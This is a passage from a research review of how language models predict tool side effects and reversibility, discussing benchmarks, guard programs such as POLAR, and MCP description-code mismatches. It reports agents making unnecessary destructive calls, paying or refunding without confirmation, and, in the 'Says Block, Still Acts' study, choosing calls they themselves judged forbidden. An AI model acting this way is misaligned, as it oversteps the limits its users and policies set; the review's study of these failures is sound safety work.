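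The 98.0% is good evidence that imperfect contracts can guide an agent to the right tool, but it is not evidence in favour of the risk labels. The tools were simulated and no email was sent, so labelling a dangerous tool "low" had no consequences for the agent. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review the contracts of tools that send, delete or share.

### Planning problems as a test of size

The best way to isolate the effect of model size is to compare models of several sizes that one company trained at about the same time. Such models have been scored on a related skill, predicting the results of actions in small invented worlds.

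*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) used 13 such worlds. In one of them, a ferry moves cars between locations, one car at a time. Each world has a complete formal definition that lists every action's preconditions and effects, so a program can work out the correct answers. The models read a plain-language description of the world and its current state. Two of the seven question types resemble the contract task. Applicability questions ask whether an action is possible now, which tests preconditions, and progression questions ask what is true after an action, which tests effects.

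Here, effects are changes in the world, as with a mutating tool. But the prompt describes the world and its current state, so a model has to guess much less than with a tool from an unfamiliar server.

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original benchmark's yes-or-no and four-option questions with open-ended ones. For instance, a model reads that a package is at a certain location and must list everything that changes when someone loads it into a truck. The correct answer is that the package is now in the truck and no longer at the location. Omitting a change or inventing one makes the whole answer wrong.

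The table gives scores for Llama 3.1, a family of models that Meta released in 2024, and GPT OSS, a pair of OpenAI models that reason at length before answering.

| Model | Effects, four options | Effects, open answer | Preconditions, four options | Preconditions, open answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 40% | 57% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87% | 65% | 84% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94% | 74% | 87% | 14% |
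| GPT OSS 20B | not reported | 72% | not reported | 3% |
| GPT OSS 120B | not reported | 79% | not reported | 0% |

Larger models predict effects more accurately, but with diminishing returns. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 39 points on the four-option questions, and going from 70 to 405 billion added 7. Each score comes from 130 questions, so a score near 70% is uncertain by about 8 points either way. The differences between the two largest Llama models and between the two GPT OSS models are about as large as this uncertainty.

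The open-ended questions about preconditions are much harder, because the model has to list every action that is possible in the current state, with no extras. The best model on this task, o1-preview, got 44%. Giving partial credit for incomplete lists would raise this to 57%. GPT OSS scored near zero, which is puzzling given how well it predicts effects. The researchers capped its output at 4,000 tokens (pieces of text). A model that reached the cap before finishing its list would score zero, but they don't say how often that happened.

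Training matters at least as much as size. GPT OSS 20B came within two points of Llama 3.1 405B on the open-ended questions about effects, although it is about a twentieth of the size. On the four-option questions, Llama 2 70B got 37% and Llama 3 70B got 86%. Llama 3 8B got 56%, beating Llama 2 70B, which is almost nine times as large.

Kokel and colleagues also trained Granite-code 8B, a small IBM model, on questions from eight of the worlds and tested it on the other five. In those five worlds, training raised its score on four-option questions about effects from 28% to 82%, while the best general-purpose model scored 96%.

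On the open questions, o1-preview predicted effects correctly 89% of the time. It missed some effects, such as that stacking a block on another leaves the top block clear. It also predicted effects that don't occur, such as a rover emptying its store of rock samples when it transmits data about them. A model that can make both kinds of mistake in such simple settings can presumably make them with business software.

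### When more text does help

*ACPBench Hard* also includes a small experiment on documentation, in which Kokel and colleagues gave the large model DeepSeek V3 the plain-language description of each world, the formal definition, or both.

| What DeepSeek V3 saw | Effects, open answer | Preconditions, open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 76% | 21% |
| Formal definition | 87% | 31% |
| Both | 88% | 32% |

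The formal definition raised the effect score by 11 points, whereas documentation lowered it in *Contract2Tool*. The wording of the added text plausibly explains the difference. A formal definition states each action's effects in exactly the terms the answer key uses. The documentation in *Contract2Tool* described the tools' output in terms that a person would find useful but that differed from those in the key.

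So the amount of text probably matters less than whether it covers what the model has to predict. The sentence "deletes the event permanently and emails all guests" helps the model more than a page on date formats. But neither experiment tested sentences like that, and the formal definitions contain no risk labels, so the experiments can't show whether clearer text would improve judgements of risk.

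DeepSeek V3 still got about one effect question in eight wrong when it had the complete formal definition. These errors come from faulty reasoning rather than missing information, so they limit how much a given model's predictions can improve with better specifications.

### No matching test for tools

These planning scores are old. The newest models tested in *ACPBench Hard* are the GPT OSS models, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and no scores on either benchmark appear to have been published for later models. The results are useful for comparing model sizes within a family, but current models may do considerably better.

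No published test appears to give tool specifications to one model family in several sizes and score its predictions of side effects, reversibility or risk. The closest is *SafeToolBench* (2025), which tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. But it asked them whether a user's instruction was risky, and an instruction can be risky even when the tool is harmless. For example, "Share my location with everyone" is risky because of the request, not because of the map tool that provides the location.

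This gap matters to anyone who wants a small, cheap model to label tools as an agent discovers them. The planning results suggest that a model with 8 billion parameters would make many more errors about effects than one with 70 billion, unless someone trained it for the task. There isn't even an indirect estimate for risk, because Babu and Iyer report risk accuracy only as an average over all their models.

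## Checks against what the code does when it runs

Running a tool and recording what changes can answer questions that its specification leaves to guesswork. Kovalenko and Redchych did this for *CAREFUL-Bench*, their extension of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of how well models call tools. The leaderboard's longer conversations give a model 128 functions in eight simulated services: a file system, a messaging app, a social network, a ticket system, a trading account, a travel agency, a car and a calculator. Its checker compares only the final state of these services with the correct one, so a model that deletes a file and recreates it scores as well as one that left the file alone. To penalise such unnecessary steps, Kovalenko and Redchych needed to know what each function does.

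### How a run produces a label

To label a function, researchers put a simulated service into a known state and recorded that state before and after calling the function. If any successful call changed the state, they labeled the function a write, their term for a mutating tool. Otherwise, they labeled it a read. They then repeated each call on the state it had left behind, and labeled a write idempotent if the repeat never changed anything further.

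The records include hidden variables that the leaderboard's checker ignores, but leave out four items that would distort the comparison, such as the random-number generators and a clock reading.

The leaderboard comes with 800 correct solutions, but these use only 81 of the 128 functions. Kovalenko and Redchych therefore added 4,388 logged conversations of six models, whose mistakes also showed what happens when calls fail. They then wrote a program that called each function from many starting states until 20 calls had succeeded, which gave 2,041 successful calls in all. The execution traces that Babu and Iyer gave their models came mostly from correctly completed tasks, which may never call some functions.

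One run that changes the state proves that a function writes, but no number of unchanged runs proves that it only reads, because an untried argument might cause a change. For example, in *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test that replays models' tool calls, a call that excludes low-income candidates changes the simulated state if some candidates match, while the same call with an empty filter changes nothing. Similarly, a repeated call that changes the state again disproves idempotence, but repeats that change nothing are only evidence for it.

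Kovalenko and Redchych report 79 reads and 49 writes, and 16 of the writes are not idempotent. Their breakdown by service instead lists 78 reads, 25 ordinary writes, 24 destructive writes, and the function `cd` by itself. Two functions probably explain the mismatch. `cd` changes only hidden state, so it is a write by their definition, but the breakdown counts it separately. `contact_customer_support` changes nothing in the simulator, so running it suggests that it is a read, but the breakdown appears to count it as destructive because most of the annotators judged that it reaches other people.

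### Functions that behave unexpectedly

`cd` changes the current folder, which later commands act on, though many people would call it read-only because it leaves every file as it was. An agent that moves to the wrong folder and then deletes `notes.txt` may delete the wrong file. The leaderboard's checker doesn't compare the current folder, so it misses a wrong `cd` unless a later call exposes it.

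Repeating a call also had some surprising results:

| Function | Effect of a second identical call | Idempotent? |
|---|---|---|
| `rm` (delete a file) | Fails and changes nothing, because the file is already gone | Yes |
| `mkdir` (create a folder), `retweet`, `cancel_order` | Fails and changes nothing | Yes |
| `cd` into a named folder | Changes nothing | Yes |
| `cd ..` (go up one folder) | Goes up another folder | No |
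| `cp` (copy a file) | Changes the state again | No |

Repeating a deletion or a cancellation is harmless in the simulator, but this result assumes that nothing else happens between the two calls. On a shared drive, a colleague could create a new file with the same name in the meantime, and the repeated `rm` would delete it.

On an ordinary computer, copying a file twice to the same destination usually leaves one copy, so a model relying on general knowledge would probably label `cp` idempotent, which is wrong for this simulator. Whether `cd` is idempotent depends on its argument, so no single label is right for the whole tool.

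The functions' descriptions would not have helped, because they cover arguments and return values, and none of the 128 indicates that a call deletes, sends or pays. A name such as `delete_message` makes the effect obvious, but a model can predict what `rm` does only if it has already learned the Unix commands the simulator is based on.

A researcher could use these labels to test prediction from specifications directly, by showing a model the 128 names, descriptions and schemas, asking which functions write and which are idempotent, and scoring the answers against the state diffs. Kovalenko and Redchych do not report such a test. Because 79 of the 128 functions are reads, a model that labels everything read-only would score 62% on the question of which functions write. The leaderboard is also public, and a model may have seen the simulators' code in training.

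A state diff also shows only what the simulator models. In the trading service, `place_order` doesn't take money from the account balance, although a real purchase would. Kovalenko and Redchych therefore use human judgement for consequences outside the simulation.

### Deciding which writes are destructive

Running code shows whether a function removed an entry, but people still have to decide whether the removal matters. Kovalenko and Redchych extended EffectWorld's definition of a destructive call to cover overwritten data and physical actions, such as braking a car. A program first proposed candidates whose state diffs showed that an entry had disappeared, a balance had changed, or a new entry had appeared in someone else's inbox, timeline or thread.

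Four annotators then labelled the functions without seeing one another's answers. Two were Kovalenko and Redchych themselves, and two were Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Fleiss' kappa among the four was 0.75 on the 49 writes and 0.80 across all 128 functions, probably because functions that don't write, such as a calculator, are easier to label.

The two people, Kovalenko and Redchych, disagreed with each other on 6 of the 49 writes, and the models disagreed with each other on 1. Kovalenko disagreed with the models on 3 or 4 writes, and Redchych disagreed with them on 9 or 10. Part of that difference may be because Kovalenko and the models had consulted the simulator's source code, while Redchych worked from a review sheet.

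On three functions, both people gave one answer and both models gave the other:

| Function | Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| `echo` | Does overwriting a file's contents delete data? | No | Yes |
| `rmdir` | Does removing an empty folder delete data? | Yes | No |
| `create_ticket` | Does filing a ticket reach other people? | No | Yes |

The models were stricter on two of these and more lenient on one. Their answer on `echo` fits the written definition better, since that definition mentions overwriting. But `echo` overwrites a file only if the file already exists, so the right answer also depends on the call.

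Both models read the simulator's source code as well as the specification, so their agreement with each other and with Kovalenko shows at most that they apply a definition much as a person who has read the same code would. It doesn't show that either model can predict effects from a specification alone. The two models also come from one company and may share habits of judgement, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Yao and colleagues got a similar result with models that also read the code.

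Kovalenko and Redchych saw the same problem when they chose the final labels. In a majority vote, two models that nearly always agree would decide every tie, so the researchers labeled a function destructive if any of the four annotators did. This rule raised the number of functions labeled destructive from 17 to 24. One of the additions was `mv`, which moves or renames a file. They had earlier cited the destructive label on `mv` as a mistake in their hand-made labels.

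The error counts depend heavily on which functions are labelled destructive. Under Kovalenko's labels, Claude Haiku 5.5 made 70 destructive calls that the tasks did not require. Under the final labels it made 201, because the final list includes `mv` and `echo`, the function models use most often to write files. The ranking of the models barely changed. A count of destructive calls therefore means little without the list of functions used to produce it, but comparisons between models are more reliable when they use the same list.

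### How often real descriptions leave out effects

The leaderboard's descriptions say nothing about effects, but they rarely say anything false. Real descriptions can be wrong, and a model that reads a wrong description correctly will still make a wrong prediction. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* measures how often this happens. Researchers at Fudan University collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python and compared each tool's specification with its code. They call a tool inconsistent if either of these holds:

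- its described function differs from its actual function
- its actual effects include one that the specification doesn't declare

An undeclared effect counts as an inconsistency, but a declared effect that never happens does not, so the second condition finds only tools whose declarations understate their effects.

The Fudan researchers did not run the tools. A program collected each tool's code, following its calls to other functions three levels deep, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the code with the specification. The researchers asked the model both whether the two were consistent and whether they were inconsistent, because the wording pushed it towards different answers. On a hand-labelled sample of real tools, the model found only 47% of the inconsistent tools when asked about consistency. When asked about inconsistency, it found all of them but raised many false alarms. If the two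 answers conflicted, the researchers used a third prompt to decide between them.

Of the 19,200 tools, 17,030 had a usable description. The researchers found 1,907 inconsistent tools, 11.2% of those with a usable description and 9.9% of the total. About a third of the servers had at least one inconsistent tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description, perhaps often because the standard Python software uses a comment in the code as the description and the developer hadn't written one.

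Most inconsistencies concern what a tool is for. The most common type, at 35.4%, is a description that overstates what the code does, such as when a tool described as searching local and cloud files searches only local ones. A model would still be right to call such a tool read-only. About 470 of the inconsistent tools (24.8%) have undeclared side effects, including changing stored data, using a lot of computing resources, and sending data to outside services.

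The researchers list several real examples:

| What the description promises | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Saves generated server code to a file | Also changes the file's permissions |
| Sends a document to a service and returns the text | Also saves intermediate files to disk |
| Converts a local PDF to Markdown | Uploads the PDF to an external service |
| Runs SQL queries "safely" on a salaries database | Runs any SQL command and commits the changes |
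| Submits an exchange order after the user approves it | Submits the order without asking |

The last example is especially dangerous for an agent. A model would correctly predict that the tool places an order, but it might not ask the user first, because according to the description the tool asks. The developer may not have meant any harm, since a description also becomes false when someone changes the code and forgets to update the text.

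Undeclared side effects limit how accurate any prediction from text can be. About 470 of 17,030 tools (2.8%) have them, so even a perfect reader of specifications would be wrong about the side effects of roughly 3 tools in 100. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers counted each tool only under its main type of inconsistency, and some tools with a misdescribed function also have undeclared effects. The detector also missed some cases. A hand check of 200 tools that it had judged consistent found 5 that were not. At that rate, it missed about 380 inconsistent tools, which would raise the share of tools with any type of inconsistency from 11% to about 13%. This is a rough estimate because it rests on only five cases.

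Models score well below a ceiling of around 97% when they classify real specifications under the schemes of Yan and of *How are AI agents used?*. False descriptions can't explain these errors, because the tests compared the models with people who had read much the same text. A model that read specifications better could therefore improve considerably before the quality of the text became the main limit.

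The few cases above the ceiling matter more than their number suggests, because an undeclared effect leads a model to miss an effect and never to raise a false alarm. A model could catch some of them by assuming that every tool writes logs or shares data without declaring it, but it would then raise false alarms on most harmless tools. About 8% of the servers also contain 60% of the inconsistent tools, so a user who connects an agent to one of them faces a much higher rate of inconsistent tools than average.

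### What models do with a correct label

Correctly predicting a tool's effects protects the user only if something acts on the prediction. To test whether models do so, Kovalenko and Redchych reran the leaderboard's 800 conversations with their labels added to the function descriptions, in the vocabulary of MCP's `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint`. They tested seven open models with at most 8 billion parameters, plus Claude Haiku 5.5.

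The hints changed average accuracy by at most 1.9 points, and no difference was statistically significant. The number of unnecessary destructive calls, which the hints should have reduced, fell slightly for three models and rose for five. Haiku's count fell from 201 to 193, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 256 to 301.

Small effects could have gone undetected, because these models are inconsistent from run to run. When Kovalenko and Redchych ran the same open model twice under conditions that made no difference, between 22 and 147 of the 800 conversations changed from pass to fail or back. The hints also used the earlier list of 17 destructive functions, while the scoring used the final list of 24, so models were penalized for using `mv` without having been warned about it.

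The models may have had little reason to use the hints. The prompt did not tell them to, and the researchers did not test one that did. The leaderboard also rewards acting at once. Its simulated user never answers questions, so a model that asks before deleting a file fails that turn. Of the 734 turns in the main category, 322 require a destructive call.

Kovalenko and Redchych removed that penalty in another experiment, in which a simulated user could approve or refuse a proposed action. Haiku's average accuracy rose by 4.4 points, mainly because the user answered its requests for clarification. But it had approval for only 53 of its 1,402 destructive calls (3.8%), and the open models had approval for at most 1.4%. These low rates do not prove that the models were careless, because the users had usually already asked for the action, and a person who has just asked an assistant to cancel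 an order may not want to confirm it.

The labels did change how the models ranked. On the leaderboard's own accuracy measure, the small open model Llama-xLAM-2-8B beat Claude Sonnet 5.5 77.0% to 71.5% in the main category. When the researchers also marked as failed any conversation with an unnecessary destructive call or a duplicated write, Sonnet led 69.0% to 62.5%. A correct label can therefore help an evaluator even when the model being evaluated doesn't use it.

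### Training a model to respect effects

Perhaps models ignore effect labels because they were never trained to use them. Kovalenko and Redchych tested this with EffectWorld by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on tasks in the simulated office. The prompt told the model to confirm before any irreversible action. Before this training, the model made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks, and training almost eliminated them.

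The trained model completed 83% of tasks in the simulated shop, where the tools were new to it, compared with 74% for the untrained model, and it used far fewer words. But it also paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 24 times in 547 tasks, compared with 7 times before training. It had learned to ask before using particular office tools, and this behavior only partly carried over to new tools with the same kind of effect.

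The tool descriptions in that training didn't mention effects, so Kovalenko and Redchych trained another version with each tool's effect and idempotence written into its description. They also renamed the office tools in a third of the office examples so that the model couldn't rely on names alone. This version made 19 unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop. The drop from 24 is not statistically significant, and 19 is still well above the untrained model's 7. They suspect that the training needed many more names for destructive tools.

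Three other small models showed the same pattern when they went through the training without effect labels:

| Model | Unconfirmed destructive calls before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7 | 24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 45 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2 | 6 |
| Falcon3-3B | 2 | 39 |

Before training, the last three models completed only 8% to 14% of the shopping tasks, so they rarely got as far as paying for anything. Their low starting numbers are therefore weak evidence that they were cautious. The result for Qwen3-4B is more informative, because it could already do most of the tasks and usually asked first.

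These results come from small models, one simulated shop and mostly a single training run for each version, so they are weak evidence about frontier models. They do show that a model can follow a rule about irreversible actions well on familiar tools and still break it on new ones, even when the new tool's description states the effect.

### When a model's judgement does not govern its action

A model can also recognise that an action is wrong and choose it anyway. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Says Block, Still Acts*, using three open models with between 24 and 32 billion parameters in a simulated workplace. Each scenario contained a task, some facts, a policy and a set of possible tool calls. In the relevant scenarios, one call would work but break the policy, for example because the recipient had no authority to receive the data.

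The researchers presented each scenario to the model in two ways. In one, the model judged the call and answered ALLOW or BLOCK. In the other, it chose its next action, and the researchers measured how strongly it preferred the forbidden call over the alternatives. Qwen3-32B correctly answered BLOCK but still preferred the forbidden call in 16 of the 60 test scenarios, Mistral-Small-3.2 did so in 35, and Gemma3-27B did so in all 60.

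One possible explanation is that the model loses the information that a call is forbidden when it moves from judging to acting. To check this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell permitted from forbidden calls using the model's internal activity while it was judging. They then applied the classifier to the model's activity while it was choosing an action. It still separated the two kinds of call fairly well, scoring between 0.76 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores are somewhat flattering because they come from the best layer of each model, but they show that the information was still present when the model chose an action.

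Chen and colleagues then altered the models' internal activity directly. They found a direction that reliably pushed the judgement towards BLOCK and applied the same push while the models were choosing an action. This had 1% to 4% of the effect of a push derived from the action choice itself. Pushing the judgement towards BLOCK therefore did almost nothing to stop the models from preferring the call.

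When the researchers wrote "Safety judgment: BLOCK" into the prompt just before the model chose, its preference for the forbidden call was much weaker than when they wrote ALLOW. This effect was at least nine times as large as that of altering the internal judgement. The researchers supplied the word themselves, so a separate model or program could supply it instead.

This seems to conflict with the result for effect hints, which were also text and made no measurable difference. Differences between the two experiments could explain it. A hint such as `destructiveHint: true` describes a tool in general and sits among many other descriptions, whereas BLOCK is a verdict on one call, placed right where the model decides. Chen and colleagues also measured how strongly a model preferred a call, which can shift without changing the model's choice, while Kovalenko and Redchych counted the calls that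 models made. No experiment has yet put a verdict derived from a tool's effects into the prompt and counted the destructive calls that follow.

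## Judging whether a particular call can be undone

An effect label describes a tool in general, but whether anyone can undo a change often depends on the call and when the agent makes it. Suppose a shop's support agent has a tool that refunds customers by adding money to their shop accounts. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, the shop can take the money back while it is still in the account. Once the customer has withdrawn it, the shop can only ask for its return. The specification and the arguments are the same in both cases, so no label based only on them can be right for both.

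Twelve specialists drew up the categories in *From Interaction to Impact*, starting with three levels of reversibility: a user can undo the action at once, in several steps, or only with outside help. During workshops they added a level for actions that can be undone only within a time limit, such as sending a message that can be retracted for two minutes. They added another for actions whose reversibility changes from stage to stage, such as placing an order that the customer can cancel before it ships but must send back afterwards. They also made a separate category for effects that remain after an undo, such as the confirmation email that cancelling an order may trigger.

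Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested such dependencies by running tools and then trying to reverse the result:

| Call | Way to undo it | When it worked | When it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | Restore a copy saved beforehand | Nobody had edited the file since | It erased a colleague's later edit |
| Record a change in Git, a program that tracks versions of files | Git's "soft reset" | The change was an ordinary one | Git lost its record that a merge was in progress |
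| Create a database table | Delete the table | Nobody had used the table | It erased a row that someone had added |
| Close a browser tab with an unsaved draft | Reopen the closed tab | The draft was in a plain text box in Chromium or Firefox | The browser was Safari, or the draft was in a rich-text editor |

The file and database failures are easy to overlook because the undo returns the system to the state it was in before the agent acted. The undo would pass a test that compares only those two states, even though a colleague has lost work. Waghmare and Sufi tried merging the saved copy with the current file. The merge kept the colleague's edit when it was in a different paragraph from the agent's, and left the file unchanged when both edits were on the same line. They used a few artificial examples of each case, chosen to test particular claims, so the results don't show how often an undo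 fails in practice.

By one standard, a call can be undone exactly only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A tool's specification doesn't have to cover any of these conditions, and the one for `cancel_event` covers none of them.

Some designs ignore these complications. *Revisable by Design* (2026) presents a theory of agents that can change course mid-task. It assigns each action a reversibility class and uses these classes to derive a "reversibility ratio" for the task. The ratio depends on the tools and is fixed before the agent starts, which is convenient for planning, but the shop's refund could change class while the agent is still working.

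### Five classes and a reviewer

Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes, each with a suggested rule for agents. The examples come from their registry of 536 tools across 20 MCP servers.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | `git_diff_staged`, which shows changes |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state | Act, then notify the user | `git_commit`, which records a change |
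| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | `create_table` |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | `git_reset`, which unstages changes |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recover it | Never act without explicit approval | `write_query`, which changes database rows |

Each tool has a base class that reflects its broadest effect. A program then checks the call's arguments against a list of rules, which can lower the class. For instance, a file-editing call in preview mode changes nothing, so it can count as R0. The rules must match a specific safe form. A database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data, so checking the first word is not enough. The program assigns R4 to any tool it doesn't recognise, unless a trusted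 server has annotated the tool.

An operator can also lower a call to R1 by arranging to save the earlier state. The original class applies unless the program receives confirmation, before the call, that the copy was saved. This doesn't work for disclosures, because a backup can't retract information that people have already read.

The program classifies calls without using a language model. AI tools helped draft the registry, but Waghmare and Sufi did not test how accurately a model assigns the classes. The program passed all 738 checks they ran against its rules. Because they derived the expected answers from its rules, this shows only that the program follows the rules.

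The closest thing to a test of the labels is Sufi's review of 150 tools. He rated the first nine interactively, approved ratings that an AI had proposed in batches for another 139, and left two unrated. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. This is not an independent check, because it largely compares two sets of AI-assisted labels.

| Class in the registry | Tools rated | Same class in the review |
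|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The two sets of labels agree on 85% of the tools in the extreme classes but only 21% of those in the three middle classes. Recognising that a tool changes nothing or makes a permanent change seems much easier than deciding how hard a change is to reverse. The overall agreement of 51% partly reflects the sample, which included every R1 and R2 tool in the registry.

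Many of the disagreements are about assumptions. The registry's convention is to rate a message R4 if its purpose is to reach outsiders, but to ignore notifications sent as a side effect of another change. Under that convention, `cancel_event` could be R1 if the calendar keeps deleted events, but a reviewer who counts the emails to guests would rate it R4. Other disagreements were mistakes, as when the AI proposed R0 for `browser_find`, which searches a web page, because it missed an option that writes the results to a file.

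Waghmare and Sufi also translated the developers' own MCP hints into the five classes for 481 tools. The resulting class differed from the registry's for 118 tools, and was higher for 85 and lower for 33. The translation can't produce R2, because no hint records that a further action could make up for a change. If approval were required for R2 and above, a client that relied on the hints would skip it for 20 tools where the registry's labels require it and ask for it for 41 where they don't. The registry's labels are drafts, so these numbers don't show whether the hints or the labels are wrong.

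### Scoring the way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that, before a call runs, searches for a sequence of calls that would reverse it. The program scores that sequence between 0 and 1 and blocks the original call if the score is below 0.80. The search relies on annotations that connect tools through five relations. Each annotation has a weight set by hand, called the anchor weight.

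| Relation | Meaning | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool exactly undoes the change | Anchor weight | None among the airline tools |
| Bounded | The tool can undo its own change while a condition holds | Anchor weight if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | Changing the baggage on a reservation |
| Compensated | A further call undoes most of the change and leaves a named cost | Anchor weight × (1 − loss weight) | Changing flights and paying the price difference |
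| Irreversibly consuming | The call uses up something for good | 0 | Spending a single-use certificate |
| External side effect | The call reaches someone or something outside | 0 | Emailing a certificate |

Take an invented hotel tool, `cancel_room`. Booking the room again makes up for a mistaken cancellation, but possibly at a higher price, so the relation is "compensated". If the annotation has an anchor weight of 0.9 and the price difference has a loss weight of 0.3, the score is:

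0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

The score of 0.63 is below 0.80, so the program blocks the cancellation. With a loss weight of 0.1, the score would be 0.81 and the call would go ahead. When an undo takes several steps, the program uses the lowest score among them, so adding a perfect second step would leave the score at 0.63.

The score combines a person's judgements about how complete the undo is and how much its cost matters, and is not the probability that an undo will succeed. The choice of threshold also matters. In one logged run, the program had at least one possible undo sequence to score in 996 decisions. For the airline, a sequence scored at least 0.50 in all of those decisions, at least 0.80 in 36.6%, and at least 0.85 in 17.6%.

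Only the "bounded" relation could handle the shop's refund. An annotator could write that the shop can reverse the refund while the credit is still in the account, and the score would fall to 0 once the customer had withdrawn it. The program would need the current balance to apply this rule. The version Kang and colleagues tested did not work out the complete state after a call or run the undo sequence to see whether it succeeded.

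A language model has only a small part in this. One prompt has a model read a tool's documentation and propose relations and weights, which is a direct prediction of reversibility from text. But these drafts don't affect the score until a person approves them. People wrote the annotations in use, and the tested program made no model calls when deciding. Kang and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the drafts were.

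### A one-word verdict without an answer key

Kang and colleagues also describe a simpler alternative, in which a model judges each call directly from the tool's name and the call's arguments, without seeing the description or the state. The model must answer REVERSIBLE or IRREVERSIBLE, and any other reply blocks the call. Their main results come from a newer critic that makes two model calls for each proposed change, also sees what has happened so far in the conversation, and blocks the change if the model fails to respond. The model was GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024.

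The paper reports neither missed effects nor false alarms for either version. Counting them would have required independent labels for the calls, which nobody made. The hand-written annotations can't serve as reference labels because they are part of the competing method. If the critic classified a flight change as reversible and the annotations did not, either could be right.

Kang and colleagues measured task reward on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Task success can be scored without knowing which actions are reversible. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run over long periods, makes this point about the earlier τ-bench, which checks whether an action was correct but not whether an agent could undo a wrong one.

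With the POLAR program in place, average reward on the airline tasks rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six agents. But across all three services, average reward improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of agent and service. The larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, lost about 0.24 on the shop tasks, where its most frequently blocked call was the return of delivered items. Customers legitimately ask for returns, so some of those blocks were probably false alarms.

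Even the airline gains are weak evidence that the scores are accurate. When Kang and colleagues allowed only the "inverse" relation, which no airline tool has, the program blocked almost every change, yet the reward for the small model Qwen3-8B still rose by 0.087. It rose by 0.080 when the program also used the bounded and compensated relations, so refusing nearly all changes worked about as well as judging each call.

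### From phone screens to websites

Tests with known correct answers exist for phone apps and websites, where a model sees the screen where the action takes place. The earliest is the 2024 study *From Interaction to Impact*. Using popular phone apps, fifteen participants made 209 usable recordings of actions that they would not want an agent to perform on its own. Annotators rated the impact of each action as minimal (an agent could go ahead), moderate (the user would want to confirm) or significant (the user would want to do it personally).

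The researchers compared five models using four prompts. In the first, they asked only for the impact level. They added the full list of impact categories, including reversibility, in the second prompt, labelled examples in the third, and step-by-step reasoning in the fourth. The table shows the accuracy of three of the models on overall impact.

| Prompt | GPT-4 with screenshots | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Ferret-UI |
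|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 25.8% | 56.0% | 13.9% |
| With categories | 51.2% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| With categories and examples | 49.3% | 47.4% | 47.9% |
| With all of these and reasoning | 58.4% | 55.0% | 46.9% |

The best result in the study was 58.4%. The annotators rated 49.3% of the recordings as moderate, so a model that always answered "moderate" would have matched or beaten 14 of the 20 combinations of model and prompt.

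The models' accuracy on reversibility ranged from 46.6% to 67.1% on a larger set of about 1,440 recordings, most of them harmless browsing from older collections. Annotators had often disagreed about reversibility, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable answers. Annotators agreed on overall impact 95.0% of the time, so ambiguity is less likely to explain the models' low scores there.

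The models often overestimated impact. For example, GPT-4 rated clearing a calculator's history as significant, although the screen showed that the history was empty. Deleting a history is usually irreversible, but here there was nothing to delete.

These models are now obsolete. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) later ran a larger test on real websites in *WebGuard*. Trained annotators labelled 4,939 actions on 193 sites as SAFE, LOW (minor and reversible) or HIGH (significant or irreversible). Annotators who couldn't tell what a button did could press it and correct the label afterwards, so the labels are based partly on observed results. However, the scale combines reversibility with stakes, so a HIGH label could mean that an action is significant, irreversible or both.

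The best general-purpose models labelled about 60% of the test actions correctly, and their errors tended to understate the risk. OpenAI's o3 recognised between 26% and 51% of the HIGH actions, depending on the group of websites and on whether it received the page as text or as a screenshot. GPT-4o mini recognised more of them, up to 80%, but was poor at recognising LOW actions, probably because it labelled many of them HIGH.

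False alarms often came from words that suggest finality. Models rated a "Checkout" button as HIGH, although pressing it may only open the next page. They also rated steps in the middle of a passport application as HIGH, even though nothing happens until the user submits the form. As in the calculator example, the models judged the kind of action without working out what the action would do at that point.

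Training on labelled examples helped far more than using a larger model. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that reads screenshots, on 1,982 of the actions. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 80%, and the share of HIGH actions it recognised rose from 20% to 76%. On social and entertainment sites, which were absent from the training data, it recognised only 67% of HIGH actions. Because it misses a third of serious actions on unfamiliar sites, it is not safe to rely on as a guard, and the researchers don't claim that it is.

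More recent work has the model predict what will happen before it judges the risk. *SeerGuard* (2026) does this for phone apps with a model trained to describe the next screen, and tests it on 102 unsafe and 102 safe tasks. The model predicted the next screen better than Mobile-World, a specialised model built on the same 8-billion-parameter base. The test measures whether and when a task becomes unsafe, but doesn't score reversibility separately.

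*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL, an earlier model in the same family as the one Zheng and colleagues trained, on camera images of robots. When asked directly, the model had almost no ability to recognise that a robot had reached a state it couldn't get back from. A simple classifier that used the model's internal image features did well, so those features contained the useful information. The classifier failed on very different kinds of task, much as the trained web model did worse on unfamiliar kinds of site.

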